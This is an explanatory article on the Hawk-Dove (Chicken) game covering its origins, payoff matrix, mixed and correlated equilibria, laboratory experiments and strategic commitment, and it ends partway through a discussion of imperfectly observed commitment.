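# The Hawk-Dove (Chicken) game when players can rewrite themselves

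## What is the Hawk-Dove game?

The Hawk-Dove game, or Chicken, is a model of a contest between two players who want the same prize. Each chooses either to press the claim (Hawk) or to give way if the other presses (Dove), without knowing the other's choice. A player who presses while the other gives way takes the whole prize. If both press, both end up worse off than if they had given way. The model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Biologists apply it to fights between animals, and political scientists apply it to nuclear standoffs.

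A single round takes a few minutes to analyse. The analysis gets much harder when a player can change its own decision rule before the contest, for instance to one that always plays Hawk. Whether that change helps depends on which rule the other player adopts, and the other player faces the same problem.

### Cars and antlers

The name Chicken comes from a dare between drivers. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Bertrand Russell (1959) described two very fast cars driving towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. When one driver swerves, the other shouts "Chicken!" Russell was writing about the nuclear stalemate. John Foster Dulles, then the American secretary of state, called his policy brinkmanship, and Russell thought it was the same game, played with hundreds of millions of other people's lives. It annoyed him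 that people call the boys who drive the cars decadent and the statesmen courageous.

Russell's description has no numbers in it, but the order of the outcomes is plain enough. Driving straight while the other swerves is best. Both swerving comes next, since neither driver can jeer at the other. Swerving alone is humiliating, and the crash is far worse than humiliation. (A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves this order as it was, but gives the other driver a strong reason to swerve.)

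Biologists reached the same game by asking why some male animals hold back when they fight over mates. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. If the winner gets the mates, natural selection might be expected to produce males that fight to kill. The usual answer in the 1960s was that restraint is good for the species, but this does not explain why a male that fought without restraint would not gain an advantage.

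George Price, a chemist who had taken up genetics, had a better answer, which he sent to the journal *Nature* in 1968, as Schwartz (2000) recounts in *Death of an Altruist*. His paper argued that the best way for an animal to fight depends on how the other animals fight. An animal that retreats may do better than its neighbours if they always attack, and an attacker will do better if they are timid. John Maynard Smith refereed the paper. Price never shortened it for publication, but he and Maynard Smith eventually wrote a different paper together.

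In that joint paper, *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price programmed five kinds of fighter and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. A fighter gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost nothing for retreating unhurt. A short contest earned a bonus of up to 20 for the time and energy saved. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics. "Mouse" never did, and ran at the first attack. Their average payoffs ranked in the same order as the drivers' (win, share, yield, crash). A Hawk that met a Mouse averaged 80 points, two Mice averaged 29 each, a Mouse that met a Hawk averaged 19.5, nearly all of it the bonus for a short contest, and two Hawks averaged −19.5 each.

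The numbers also support Price's idea. A lone Mouse in a population of Hawks scores higher than the Hawks, and a lone Hawk in a population of Mice scores higher than the Mice, so each type can invade a population of the other. In the simulation, "Retaliator" resisted invasion. It fought by the conventions until attacked and then hit back. Retaliation needs a contest with several moves, so the one-move version that became standard can't include it.

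Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976) uses the name Dove for the strategy earlier called Mouse. It is unclear who chose the bird names. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when everybody was talking about hawks and doves. Khan credits Price with the names in *The Price of Altruism*, a post about Oren Harman's biography of Price.

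The Hawk-Dove game can describe both drivers, who think about what they are doing, and snakes, which presumably do not. Looking back in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith wrote that "in our theory, natural selection replaces reason." The arithmetic is the same whether a payoff is the change in an animal's expected number of offspring or a measure of how much a person prefers one outcome to another.

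### The payoff matrix

V is the value of the prize, and C is the cost of losing a fight. If two Hawks meet, they fight until one is hurt. Each gets V half the time and −C the other half, so its *expected payoff*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is (V − C)/2. If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves either split the prize or settle peacefully who gets it, with even chances, so the expected payoff is V/2 each either way.

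| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Hawk** | (V − C)/2, (V − C)/2 | V, 0 |
| **You play Dove** | 0, V | V/2, V/2 |

Your payoff comes first in each cell. The game also requires C to be greater than V. Otherwise, fighting another Hawk would give you at least as high a payoff as yielding, and nobody would have a reason to back down.

From here on, the prize is worth 4 and losing a fight is worth −12, except in calculations that test the effect of different values.

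| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Hawk** | −4, −4 | 4, 0 |
| **You play Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

The two players' payoffs add up to 4, the whole prize, in every cell except the crash, where they add up to −8. So as long as at least one player gives way, their moves only affect how the prize is divided. Only a crash reduces the total, by 12 points.

### Three equilibria

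A *strategy* specifies what a player will do in every situation it might face. In a single round where neither player sees anything beforehand, there is only one such situation, so a strategy is either a single move (a *pure* strategy) or fixed odds for choosing randomly between the moves (a *mixed* strategy).

A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The best response to Hawk is Dove, because 0 is more than −4, and the best response to Dove is Hawk, because 4 is more than 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

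Two of the four cells are equilibria, the mirror-image cells where one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. The Hawk player would drop from 4 to 2 by switching, and the Dove player would drop from 0 to −4. The other two cells are not equilibria because either player could gain by switching, going from −4 to 0 if both play Hawk or from 2 to 4 if both play Dove.

The third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose the other player plays Hawk with probability p. Compared with Dove, playing Hawk gains you 2 if the other turns out to be a Dove (4 in place of 2) and loses you 4 if the other turns out to be a Hawk (−4 in place of 0). The two moves pay the same when

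2(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 1/3.

In general, the gain is V/2, the loss is (C − V)/2, and the two strategies have equal payoffs when p = V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker derived the same ratio, but wrote D instead of C for the cost of injury.

Your best response is Hawk if the other player plays Hawk less than a third of the time, and Dove if they play it more often than that. You are willing to randomise only if they play Hawk exactly a third of the time, and the same is true for them. So if either player randomises in equilibrium, both must play Hawk with probability 1/3. The only other equilibria are the two in which one player always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove.

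What is it worth? Both play Hawk 1/3 × 1/3 of the time, so there is a crash one time in nine. Both play Dove four times in nine. In the remaining four ninths one player wins and the other yields, with each equally likely to be the winner. A player's expected payoff is therefore

(1/9)(−4) + (2/9)(4) + (2/9)(0) + (4/9)(2) = 4/3.

Two Doves would each get 2 points. Each player averages 2/3 of a point less than that because one game in nine ends in a crash that destroys 12 points. This is an average loss of 4/3 points per game, split between the two players.

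The 1/3 can also be the share of a large population that always plays Hawk, while the rest always play Dove. A random opponent is then a Hawk with probability 1/3, and both types do equally well. The open textbook chapter *The Biological Origins of Evolutionary Game Theory* treats the two readings as interchangeable, provided that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A population can also reach the balance without anyone working it out. In his lecture notes, *Modeling Human Behavior* (2026), Hilbe simulates 200 individuals, 20 of whom start as Hawks, with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 3. Occasionally, one individual compares its payoff with that of another picked at random, and copies the other's move if the other is doing better. The share of Hawks rises until it fluctuates around V/C, which is 2/3 here.

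A single pair of players has no population history to rely on. The game has three equilibria, and the players rank two of them in opposite order. They cannot work out which equilibrium they are in from best-response reasoning alone.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In any game of this shape, the best reply to Dove depends on whether winning is better than sharing, and the best reply to Hawk depends on whether yielding is better than crashing. Both are true in Hawk-Dove, so the best reply to each move is the opposite move. Other orderings of the payoffs give the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

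If the harm from a fight, C, falls from 12 to 2, Hawk against Hawk gets (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is better than the 0 for yielding. Hawk is then the best reply to both Hawk and Dove, so both players choose it and get 1 each, although two Doves would get 2 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with these incentives a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. In the story, confessing is the Hawk move and staying silent is the Dove move.

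Suppose fighting still does little harm, but sharing is now worth 5 each, more than the 4 for winning. The best reply to Dove becomes Dove, while the best reply to Hawk is still Hawk, which makes this the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can go off alone after rabbits, which are easier to catch but worth less. Hunting rabbits takes the place of Hawk here, though it isn't aggressive. According to *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013), the best option is to do the same as the other hunter.

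| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to Dove | Best reply to Hawk | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove | win > share > yield > crash | Hawk | Dove | one Hawk, one Dove (two ways) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | win > share > crash > yield | Hawk | Hawk | both Hawk |
| Stag Hunt | share > win > crash > yield | Dove | Hawk | both Dove, or both Hawk |

In the last combination, sharing beats winning and yielding beats crashing, so Dove is always the better choice and there is no conflict to study. Only one of the four combinations makes each player want to do the opposite of the other. It requires both that winning against a Dove beats sharing with it and that yielding to a Hawk beats crashing.

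*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) classes Hawk-Dove as only a weak social dilemma, because some cooperation survives in equilibrium. That is fair if we consider only the total payoff, since an equilibrium with one Hawk and one Dove wastes none of it. But the other player's choice is harder to predict in Hawk-Dove than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If two players each expect the other to play Dove, both will play Hawk and fight, even though each responded sensibly to what they expected.

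### When the crash is much worse

In the running example, a crash costs each player 4 points, as much as a win gains. Chicken matrices usually make the crash far worse, as a real car crash would be. The one in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives 0 to each driver if both swerve, 1 to the winner, −1 to a driver who swerves alone, and −10 to each in a crash. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs never changes which move is better. Adding 1 to each payoff gives 2 for a win, 1 for sharing, 0 for yielding and −9 for a crash, which is the Hawk-Dove matrix with V = 2 and C = 20. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred.

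The same thing happens if C rises in the running example. With V = 4 and C = 400, each player plays Hawk one time in a hundred, and they crash once in 10,000 rounds. Oddly, both players are better off than before, with the mixed equilibrium now worth 1.98 to each, up from 4/3. A crash destroys C points between the two players and happens with probability (V/C)², so the expected loss is V²/C, which shrinks as C grows. In the two pure equilibria, the winner still gets 4 and the loser still gets 0.

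This holds only for players who have adjusted their odds perfectly to the new stakes, so it doesn't mean that deadlier contests are safer. If two players kept playing Hawk a third of the time after the cost rose to 400, each would lose about 20 points per round on average.

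## Why does best-response reasoning not say which move to make?

To find a best response, a player needs a probability p that the opponent will play Hawk. In the running example, the expected payoff is 4 − 8p for Hawk and 2 − 2p for Dove, so Hawk is better only when p is below 1/3.

The payoff matrix doesn't contain the probability that the opponent will play Hawk. A player could estimate it from a record of past contests or from knowing that the opponent was timid. In a symmetric game between strangers, both players have the same moves, payoffs and information, and neither has anything to base an estimate on.

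*Naive decision theory* is the rule of choosing the best response to the move you expect, while treating that move as fixed. It works well for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather doesn't depend on your decision or on anyone's prediction of it. In Chicken, though, the other driver is trying to predict you, so their move can depend on what they think you will do.

### Guessing the other player's guess

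With no evidence either way, you might start by treating the two moves as equally likely. At p = 1/2, the expected payoff is 0 for Hawk and 1 for Dove, so Dove is the better move. But the other player has no evidence either, and the same reasoning leads them to Dove. That gives you good reason to think p is close to 0, which makes Hawk the better move. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about two friends who are choosing between parties and hope to meet, where reasoning from an even guess also gives you reason to reject that guess.

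Thinking further doesn't settle which move to make. If you can see that the other player is about to yield, they can see the same about you, and you will both switch to Hawk. You will then both foresee the crash and switch back to Dove, and then to Hawk again. The answer is Dove after an odd number of steps and Hawk after an even number, and there is no natural place to stop. A player who reasons exactly one step further than the opponent always gets a best response, but going two steps further gives the same move as the opponent's, which is never a best response in this game.

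The alternation comes from assuming that both players reason alike. Without that assumption, the chain of beliefs can settle, but it can settle on either move. You play Hawk because you expect Dove. You expect Dove because you think the other player expects you to play Hawk, and you think they expect this because they believe that you expect Dove. This chain is consistent, but so is its mirror image, in which you yield. If each player adopts the chain that favours them, both play Hawk and crash. The textbook concludes that either move in Chicken is defensible given suitable beliefs, and that it is a puzzle how a rational player could come to hold any of them.

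Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raised this worry about Nash equilibrium in general. A player has reason to play their part only if they think the other will, and the other is in the same position. He wrote that this will sound circular to many people: "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling." Aumann and Adam Brandenburger later worked out what players would have to know to be in a Nash equilibrium. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) summarise the result in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*. The players must know not only each other's payoffs and rationality, but also what each expects the other to do. Two strangers in Hawk-Dove don't know what the other expects.

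### The mixed equilibrium as advice

The mixed equilibrium seems to solve this problem because it treats both players alike. Each plays Hawk with probability 1/3, and if each expects this of the other, both are right.

The mixed equilibrium is weak advice for a single player. Against an opponent who plays Hawk a third of the time, Hawk, Dove and every mixture of the two have the same expected payoff, 4/3. The player therefore has no reason to prefer the equilibrium odds to any other choice.

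If you play Hawk exactly a third of the time, the other player expects the same payoff from Hawk as from Dove. Making them indifferent doesn't benefit you, and you would rather they leaned towards Dove.

Oddly, this means that the player who values the prize more gets it less often. Suppose the prize is worth 8 to you and still only 4 to the other player, with the cost of losing a fight unchanged. To keep you indifferent, the other player must now play Hawk 2/3 of the time, while you stay at 1/3. You then take the prize unopposed one time in nine, and they take it unopposed four times in nine. Two people thinking about what to do seem unlikely to arrive at this.

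John Harsanyi published a well-known reply to the indifference problem in 1973, now called *purification*. In his model nobody randomises. Instead, each player's payoffs differ a little from the ones in the matrix, in a way that only that player knows. One driver slightly enjoys the risk and another has a headache. Suppose that playing Hawk brings each player an extra t points, where t is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, independently for the two players. If the other player plays Hawk with probability h, then Hawk beats Dove by 2 − 6h + t. You should therefore play Hawk if your t is above 6h − 2. If both players use the same cutoff, h must equal the chance that t is above it:

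h = (0.1 − (6h − 2)) / 0.2, which gives h = 2.1/6.2, or about 0.339.

The cutoff is about 0.032, so a player whose t is 0.05 has a definite reason to play Hawk, and a player whose t is 0.02 has a definite reason to play Dove. As the range of t shrinks towards zero, h approaches 1/3.

Each player does what they slightly prefer, but their choice looks random to an opponent or anyone else watching. In Aumann's similar account, each player always picks a definite move, and the probabilities describe other people's uncertainty about it.

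Harsanyi's purification gives players a reason to produce the equilibrium odds if both expect the mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't explain why they should expect it, so it doesn't help a player who has no idea what to expect. The cutoff of 0.032 is correct only if the other player uses it too, and the game with small private differences still has both lopsided equilibria. Against someone who always plays Hawk, an extra 0.1 points does not make up for a loss of 4.

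### A population of Hawks and Doves

Biologists can read the 1/3 as the share of Hawks in a population. Their main concept is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which resists invasion by any rare alternative once nearly everyone uses it. A strategy S is stable in this sense if every alternative T does worse against S than S does against itself. If some T does equally well against S, then S must do better against T than T does against itself.

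In the running example, every strategy earns 4/3 against the 1/3 mixture, so the tie-breaking condition determines whether the mixture is evolutionarily stable. Let T be a strategy that plays Hawk with probability q. Against T, the 1/3 mixture earns 6(1/3 − q)² more than T earns against itself, which is positive for every q except 1/3. For example, if T is pure Hawk, the mixture loses 4/3 on average against it, while a second Hawk would lose 4. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) notes that the mixed equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in Chicken.

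Nobody has to choose the odds, so indifference is no longer an obstacle. As in Hilbe's simulation, only a few individuals change at a time, so the share of Hawks moves gradually towards the equilibrium. Two people reasoning about each other overshoot it because both switch completely at every step.

On the population reading, 1/3 is the right estimate of p if your opponent is drawn at random from a population that has settled down. But both moves then have the same expected payoff, so you still have no reason to pick one. If no such population exists, you don't have this basis for the estimate.

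The result also depends on who meets whom. Suppose the population splits into two groups, and members of each group meet only members of the other. If one group has slightly more Hawks than the 1/3 mixture, Dove becomes the better move for the other group. As that group plays Dove more often, Hawk becomes even better for the first. The mixture is now unstable, and one group ends up all Hawks and the other all Doves.

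Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions on the same people. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. The prize was 12 points and a lost fight took away 18, so the mixed equilibrium had 2/3 Hawks. They also added 3 points to every payoff. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, during which students could switch moves at any time while their earnings accumulated. Each student played against everyone else in the room for ten periods and against only the other half of the room for the other ten. The experimenters never told the students which arrangement was in force.

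When everyone played everyone, the share of Hawks reached about 2/3 within seconds and stayed there. With two groups, the shares moved apart, and by the end of a period the more hawkish group had on average 60 percentage points more Hawks than the other. The average gap was 23 points in the single population, where chance alone would produce about 21. The separation was incomplete, but impressive given that full separation would pay one side 15 and the other 3. The students' total earnings rose from 55% to 77% of the maximum because there were fewer fights.

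Luck partly determined which group became the Hawks. The computer assigned everyone a random move at the start of each period. When these moves clearly favoured the group that had ended the previous period as the Hawks, that group became the Hawks again about 90% of the time. When they clearly favoured the other group, either group was about equally likely to become the Hawks.

In the experiment's single population, students were nearly indifferent between the two moves because they paid almost the same. Only about 60% were playing the better-paying move at any moment, and this didn't improve with practice. With two groups, where the wrong move reduced payoffs more, the figure rose to about 80%. Students also didn't each mix in the equilibrium proportions. According to the paper's *Online Appendices*, about half of the players spent at least 80% of a period on one move. This is close to what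 Harsanyi's model predicts, although many of the others kept switching.

### A coin toss

Otherwise identical players could choose their moves by which of the two groups they were in. Two strangers can instead use a coin flip they both see. On heads, you play Hawk and the other player plays Dove, and on tails you swap.

Heads and tails each lead to one of the two pure equilibria, so neither player, even the one who lost the toss, can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. Each gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time. The average of 2 equals what two Doves would each get and is better than the 4/3 from the mixed equilibrium, and there are no crashes.

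The coin works only if both players see it and each knows that the other sees it. They must also agree on which side favours whom. If each thinks that heads means "I play Hawk", they both play Hawk on heads and both play Dove on tails, and average −1. Each must also expect the other to follow the coin, which would be a mistake if the other had already committed to Hawk. The players therefore still need a belief about each other, but a custom or a conversation can supply it.

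Two animals can use any difference they both notice, such as who arrived first, to decide which of them plays Hawk. Under the convention called *Bourgeois*, the owner of a territory plays Hawk and the intruder plays Dove. If each animal is the owner half the time, it averages 2 against others that follow the convention. A rare animal that always plays Hawk fights whenever it intrudes and wins whenever it is the owner, so it averages 0. One that always plays Dove averages 1. Since both do worse than animals that follow Bourgeois, a population that follows the convention is stable once animals can react to ownership.

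The arithmetic is the same for the opposite convention, in which the intruder plays Hawk and the owner leaves. *Common Knowledge AND Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, discusses why Bourgeois is common and its opposite almost never seen, even when the incumbent has little or no physical advantage. The payoffs used here can't explain this, since they make the two conventions equally good. The slides suggest an explanation based on what each side believes about the other's beliefs, and on the fact that incumbents sometimes do have an advantage.

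### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea behind the coin in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain it with a mediator who picks a pair of moves at random, using odds that both players know, and tells each player only their own move. If neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys, the odds form a *correlated equilibrium*. With a fair coin, the mediator picks each of the two outcomes in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove half the time.

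Keeping the messages private can make both players better off than any coin would. Aumann gives a Chicken game in which two Doves get 6 each, two Hawks get 0 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 7 and the Dove gets 2. The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal chances: both play Dove, only you play Hawk, or only the other player does. If your message is Hawk, you know the other player's is Dove, so you obey and get 7 instead of 6. If your message is Dove, the other player's is equally likely to be Hawk or Dove. Obeying then gives you an average of (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and disobeying gives you (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, so you obey. Each player averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium and 4½ with a coin.

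The gain comes from the outcome in which both play Dove, where the payoffs total 12 instead of 9. In the running example the total is never more than 4, so no arrangement that treats the players equally can give each of them more than the 2 they get with the coin.

Aumann also proved in 1987 that rational players produce a correlated equilibrium without a mediator if two assumptions hold. The first is a *common prior*, meaning that the players would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. The second is *common knowledge* that each player maximises their expected payoff, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

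The theorem doesn't determine which move a player should make in Hawk-Dove. The coin is a correlated equilibrium, but so are all three Nash equilibria, and rationality alone isn't enough to select one. The theorem also assumes a common prior, which includes shared probabilities for what each player will do, and that is much of what the players were missing. Duffy and Feltovich report Faruk Gul's objection that such a prior is hard to justify unless some earlier stage of the game explains where it came from.

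### Do people follow recommendations?

Duffy and Feltovich tested a mediator in a laboratory experiment. In their version of Chicken, a Hawk who met a Dove earned 9 and the Dove earned 3, two Doves earned 7 each, and two Hawks earned nothing. The moves had neutral names. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Hawk 2/5 of the time and earns 5.4 on average. They ran 16 sessions with 12 people in each. Each person played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents.

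Without recommendations, the overall results were close to the mixed equilibrium. Both players chose Hawk in 15.9% of games (the prediction was 16%), and both chose Dove in 34.3% (predicted 36%). But only seven of the 16 sessions stayed close to the mixed equilibrium, while the other nine leaned towards one of the lopsided equilibria.

In the rounds with recommendations, each session used one of four sets of odds for the recommendations, and the experimenters announced these odds. Three of the sets were correlated equilibria. In the fourth, called "very good", both players were usually told to play Dove. This would pay well if both obeyed, but it gave each player a reason to play Hawk instead.

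| Recommendations | One Hawk, one Dove | Both Dove | Both Hawk | Payoff if both obey | How often people obeyed | Rate predicted by the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| Good | 67% | 33% | 0% | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| Bad | 80% | 0% | 20% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good (not an equilibrium) | 20% | 80% | 0% | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

People mostly obeyed the recommendations when they formed an equilibrium and paid better than playing without them. They largely ignored the bad set, even though obeying it was a best response to an opponent who obeyed.

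Even the coin toss only partly worked. Crashes fell from 15.9% to 11.3% of games, and average earnings were 5.65, short of 6. People obeyed 78% of the time when told to play Dove but only 57% of the time when told to play Hawk. This was too cautious, because given how often their opponents obeyed, a player told to play Hawk would average about 7.0 by obeying and 6.1 by playing Dove. Players told to play Dove also earned more by obeying.

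Doubt about whether the other player will obey seems to explain much of the disobedience. In an earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma (2007), people followed private recommendations in a Chicken game about 80% of the time. They followed them more often when their opponent was a computer program that always obeyed. This held even when another person received the program's earnings, so feelings about who got the money probably don't explain the difference.

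Unlike a pair that meets once, a pair that plays repeatedly can use its own history as a signal. Friedman and colleagues had pairs play Chicken many times without a mediator or communication. In some versions, where players did not know each other's payoffs but could see what their other move would have earned, average play came close to a lopsided equilibrium. In others, many pairs settled on sharing, which in this game paid more in total than one Hawk and one Dove.

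### A single choice between strangers

Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026) studied that harder case in *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* They had 1,120 British adults play Hawk-Dove once, online, with no signal and no feedback. The prize was 120 points, and the cost of a fight ranged from 136 to 440 points. Hawk was the best response for anyone who expected fewer than 88% of opponents to play Hawk at the lowest cost, or fewer than 27% at the highest.

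Of the people with no time limit, 30.7% chose Hawk, compared with 40.4% of those who had ten seconds to decide, 23.9% of those who had to wait at least a minute, and 22.1% of those who also had to write down their reasons while they waited. The waiting period alone did not have a statistically significant effect, but the two waiting groups combined played Hawk significantly less often than people with no time limit. The time-pressure result needs some care, because people who overran the ten seconds account for the higher rate.

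The researchers then asked everyone what percentage of the other players had chosen Hawk, and paid them for accurate answers. Only 30% of the people with no time limit, and 38% of those who had to write down their reasons, had made the best response to their own estimate. Both rates are lower than the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Much of this seems to come from a general preference for Dove. People with no time limit expected roughly 45% of the others to play Hawk, which made Hawk the better reply at the lower costs, but they were not significantly more likely to choose Hawk at those costs. They may have cared about something other than points, such as avoiding a fight. They also gave their estimates after choosing, so the estimates may not match the beliefs they acted on, if they had any definite belief when they chose.

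## What does a player gain by committing to Hawk?

When two strangers play once, neither knows what the other expects. A *commitment*, an irreversible restriction on a player's own later moves, can remove this problem. Suppose you can bind yourself to Hawk or Dove before the contest, and the other player can see your choice but cannot bind themselves. They then know your move, and you can work out how they will respond.

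The players now move one after the other, so you can solve the game by starting with the last move. The other player will answer Hawk with Dove, and Dove with Hawk. You therefore commit to Hawk, which gets you the whole prize of 4, rather than Dove, which gets you 0.

If you commit to Hawk and the other player responds with Dove, you reach the equilibrium that favours you. You get 8/3 points more than in the mixed equilibrium and 2 more than from a coin toss, and there is no crash. The other player is right to follow naive decision theory here, because your move really is fixed, but they get no points.

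A weaker commitment also works. If you bind yourself to play Hawk with probability q, and the other player can see q but not the result of the draw, Dove is their best response whenever q is above 1/3. You then average 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q, so committing to Hawk half the time gets you 3, and committing fully gets you the maximum of 4. Von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that, in general, a player who can commit to odds in this way does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

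### Steering wheels and house prices

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave the best-known example in his book *On Escalation* (1965). His skilful Chicken player arrives drunk, tosses empty whisky bottles from the car and wears very dark glasses. Once the car is moving fast, he pulls off the steering wheel and throws that out too. Kahn wrote that this wins the game if the other driver is watching, but that the player has a problem if the other driver isn't.

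Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In a passage from the book excerpted by the Hudson Institute, he defined them by the rational advantage a person can get from acting irrationally, or from being expected to. Being drunk and wearing dark glasses make the driver seem unlikely to swerve, while throwing away the steering wheel makes swerving impossible.

The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out the theory some years earlier. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he says the idea came to him as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw people using the idea all the time.

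Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets his price. The bet changes what he is willing to pay, so he hasn't deceived anyone.

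In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling treats the power to commit as equivalent to moving first. But he notes that committing first does not guarantee a win, because the result still depends on what the second player does. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he discusses the small American garrison in West Berlin. It could not have stopped a Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers, and the United States could then hardly have stayed out of the war.

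### When committing fails

The 4-point calculation assumed that you cannot undo the commitment, that you make it before the other player settles on a move, that they see it, and that they respond with the move that gives them the most points.

Suppose first that Kahn's driver has a spare steering wheel under the seat, and the other driver knows it. The other driver can keep going straight, which leaves Kahn's driver to choose between −4 for crashing and 0 for swerving. He will fit the spare wheel and swerve.

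The house buyer's bet has a similar weakness. The third person receives nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if they refuse. Schelling noted that the buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would then have to negotiate with all of them.

Timing matters because a player who has already committed to Hawk can't respond to your commitment. Against such a player, you get −4 by committing and 0 by yielding. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If their letters cross, they may be bound to incompatible demands. It can help if the other side knows their letter can't reach you, because it then can't deter you from signing your own.

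A commitment can't deter the other side if they don't know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack. It plans to announce the machine a few days later, but an attack comes first.

In the running example, suppose the other player notices your commitment with probability s and plays Dove if they notice it, Hawk if they don't. You get 4 with probability s and −4 otherwise, an average of 8s − 4. This is more than the 4/3 from the mixed equilibrium only if s is above 2/3. If the loser of a fight lost 400 instead of 12, s would have to be above 99%.

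An opponent who misses the commitment might not play Hawk. If they play Hawk with probability h, your chance of meeting a Hawk is h(1 − s), and committing beats the mixed equilibrium whenever this is below 1/3. Against someone who plays the equilibrium odds unless they see a commitment, even a small chance of being noticed makes committing better. Committing is dangerous against an opponent who plays Hawk when they see no commitment because they assume you will yield.

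Finally, the other player may see the commitment, understand it and play Hawk anyway. Schelling allowed for a seller so enraged by the bet that he spitefully refuses to sell. As before, committing beats the mixed equilibrium only if the other player gives way more than two thirds of the time.

### If the other player might misread the commitment

Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the first mover's advantage, so committing to Hawk with s at 99% may be less safe than it looks.

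The argument concerns equilibria in pure strategies, where each player makes a definite choice that the other expects. The second player is therefore certain of the first player's move before she sees any signal of it. If a signal contradicts her expectation, she concludes that the signal is wrong. Because she ignores all signals, the first player can't influence her and should choose the best response to her move. Each player's move is then a best response to the other's, so the pair must be a pure equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once.

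Bagwell's example has only one such equilibrium, and it is worse for the first mover than successful commitment. Hawk-Dove has two, so the result is less drastic. The equilibrium in which you play Hawk and the other player plays Dove survives the noise. So does the reverse, in which the other player is certain that you will play Dove, dismisses any sign of a commitment as an error, and plays Hawk. Committing would then get you −4. With perfect observation, this second equilibrium depends on an empty threat, because a player who saw your commitment would not play Hawk against it. With slight noise, the threat is consistent with rational play.

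But it requires near certainty. Suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and the other player thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance you would commit. After a signal that you have committed, the probability that you really have is

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

This is well above 1/3, so they play Dove. They would do so even if their initial probability were only about 1 in 200.

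Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) answered Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* by showing that his game always has a mixed-strategy equilibrium close to the first mover's best outcome when the noise is small. According to Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Bagwell had noticed such an equilibrium himself. The equilibrium works because the first mover occasionally fails to commit, which gives the second mover a reason to take signals seriously.

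*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. The first mover had two moves, which we can call tough and soft. If the second mover chose the best response, the tough move earned the first mover 4.80 marks and the soft move 3.20. But against any fixed choice by the second mover, the soft move earned the first mover more. Bagwell's argument therefore predicts the soft move whenever there is noise. Each version had 20 first movers, who played five rounds against different opponents.

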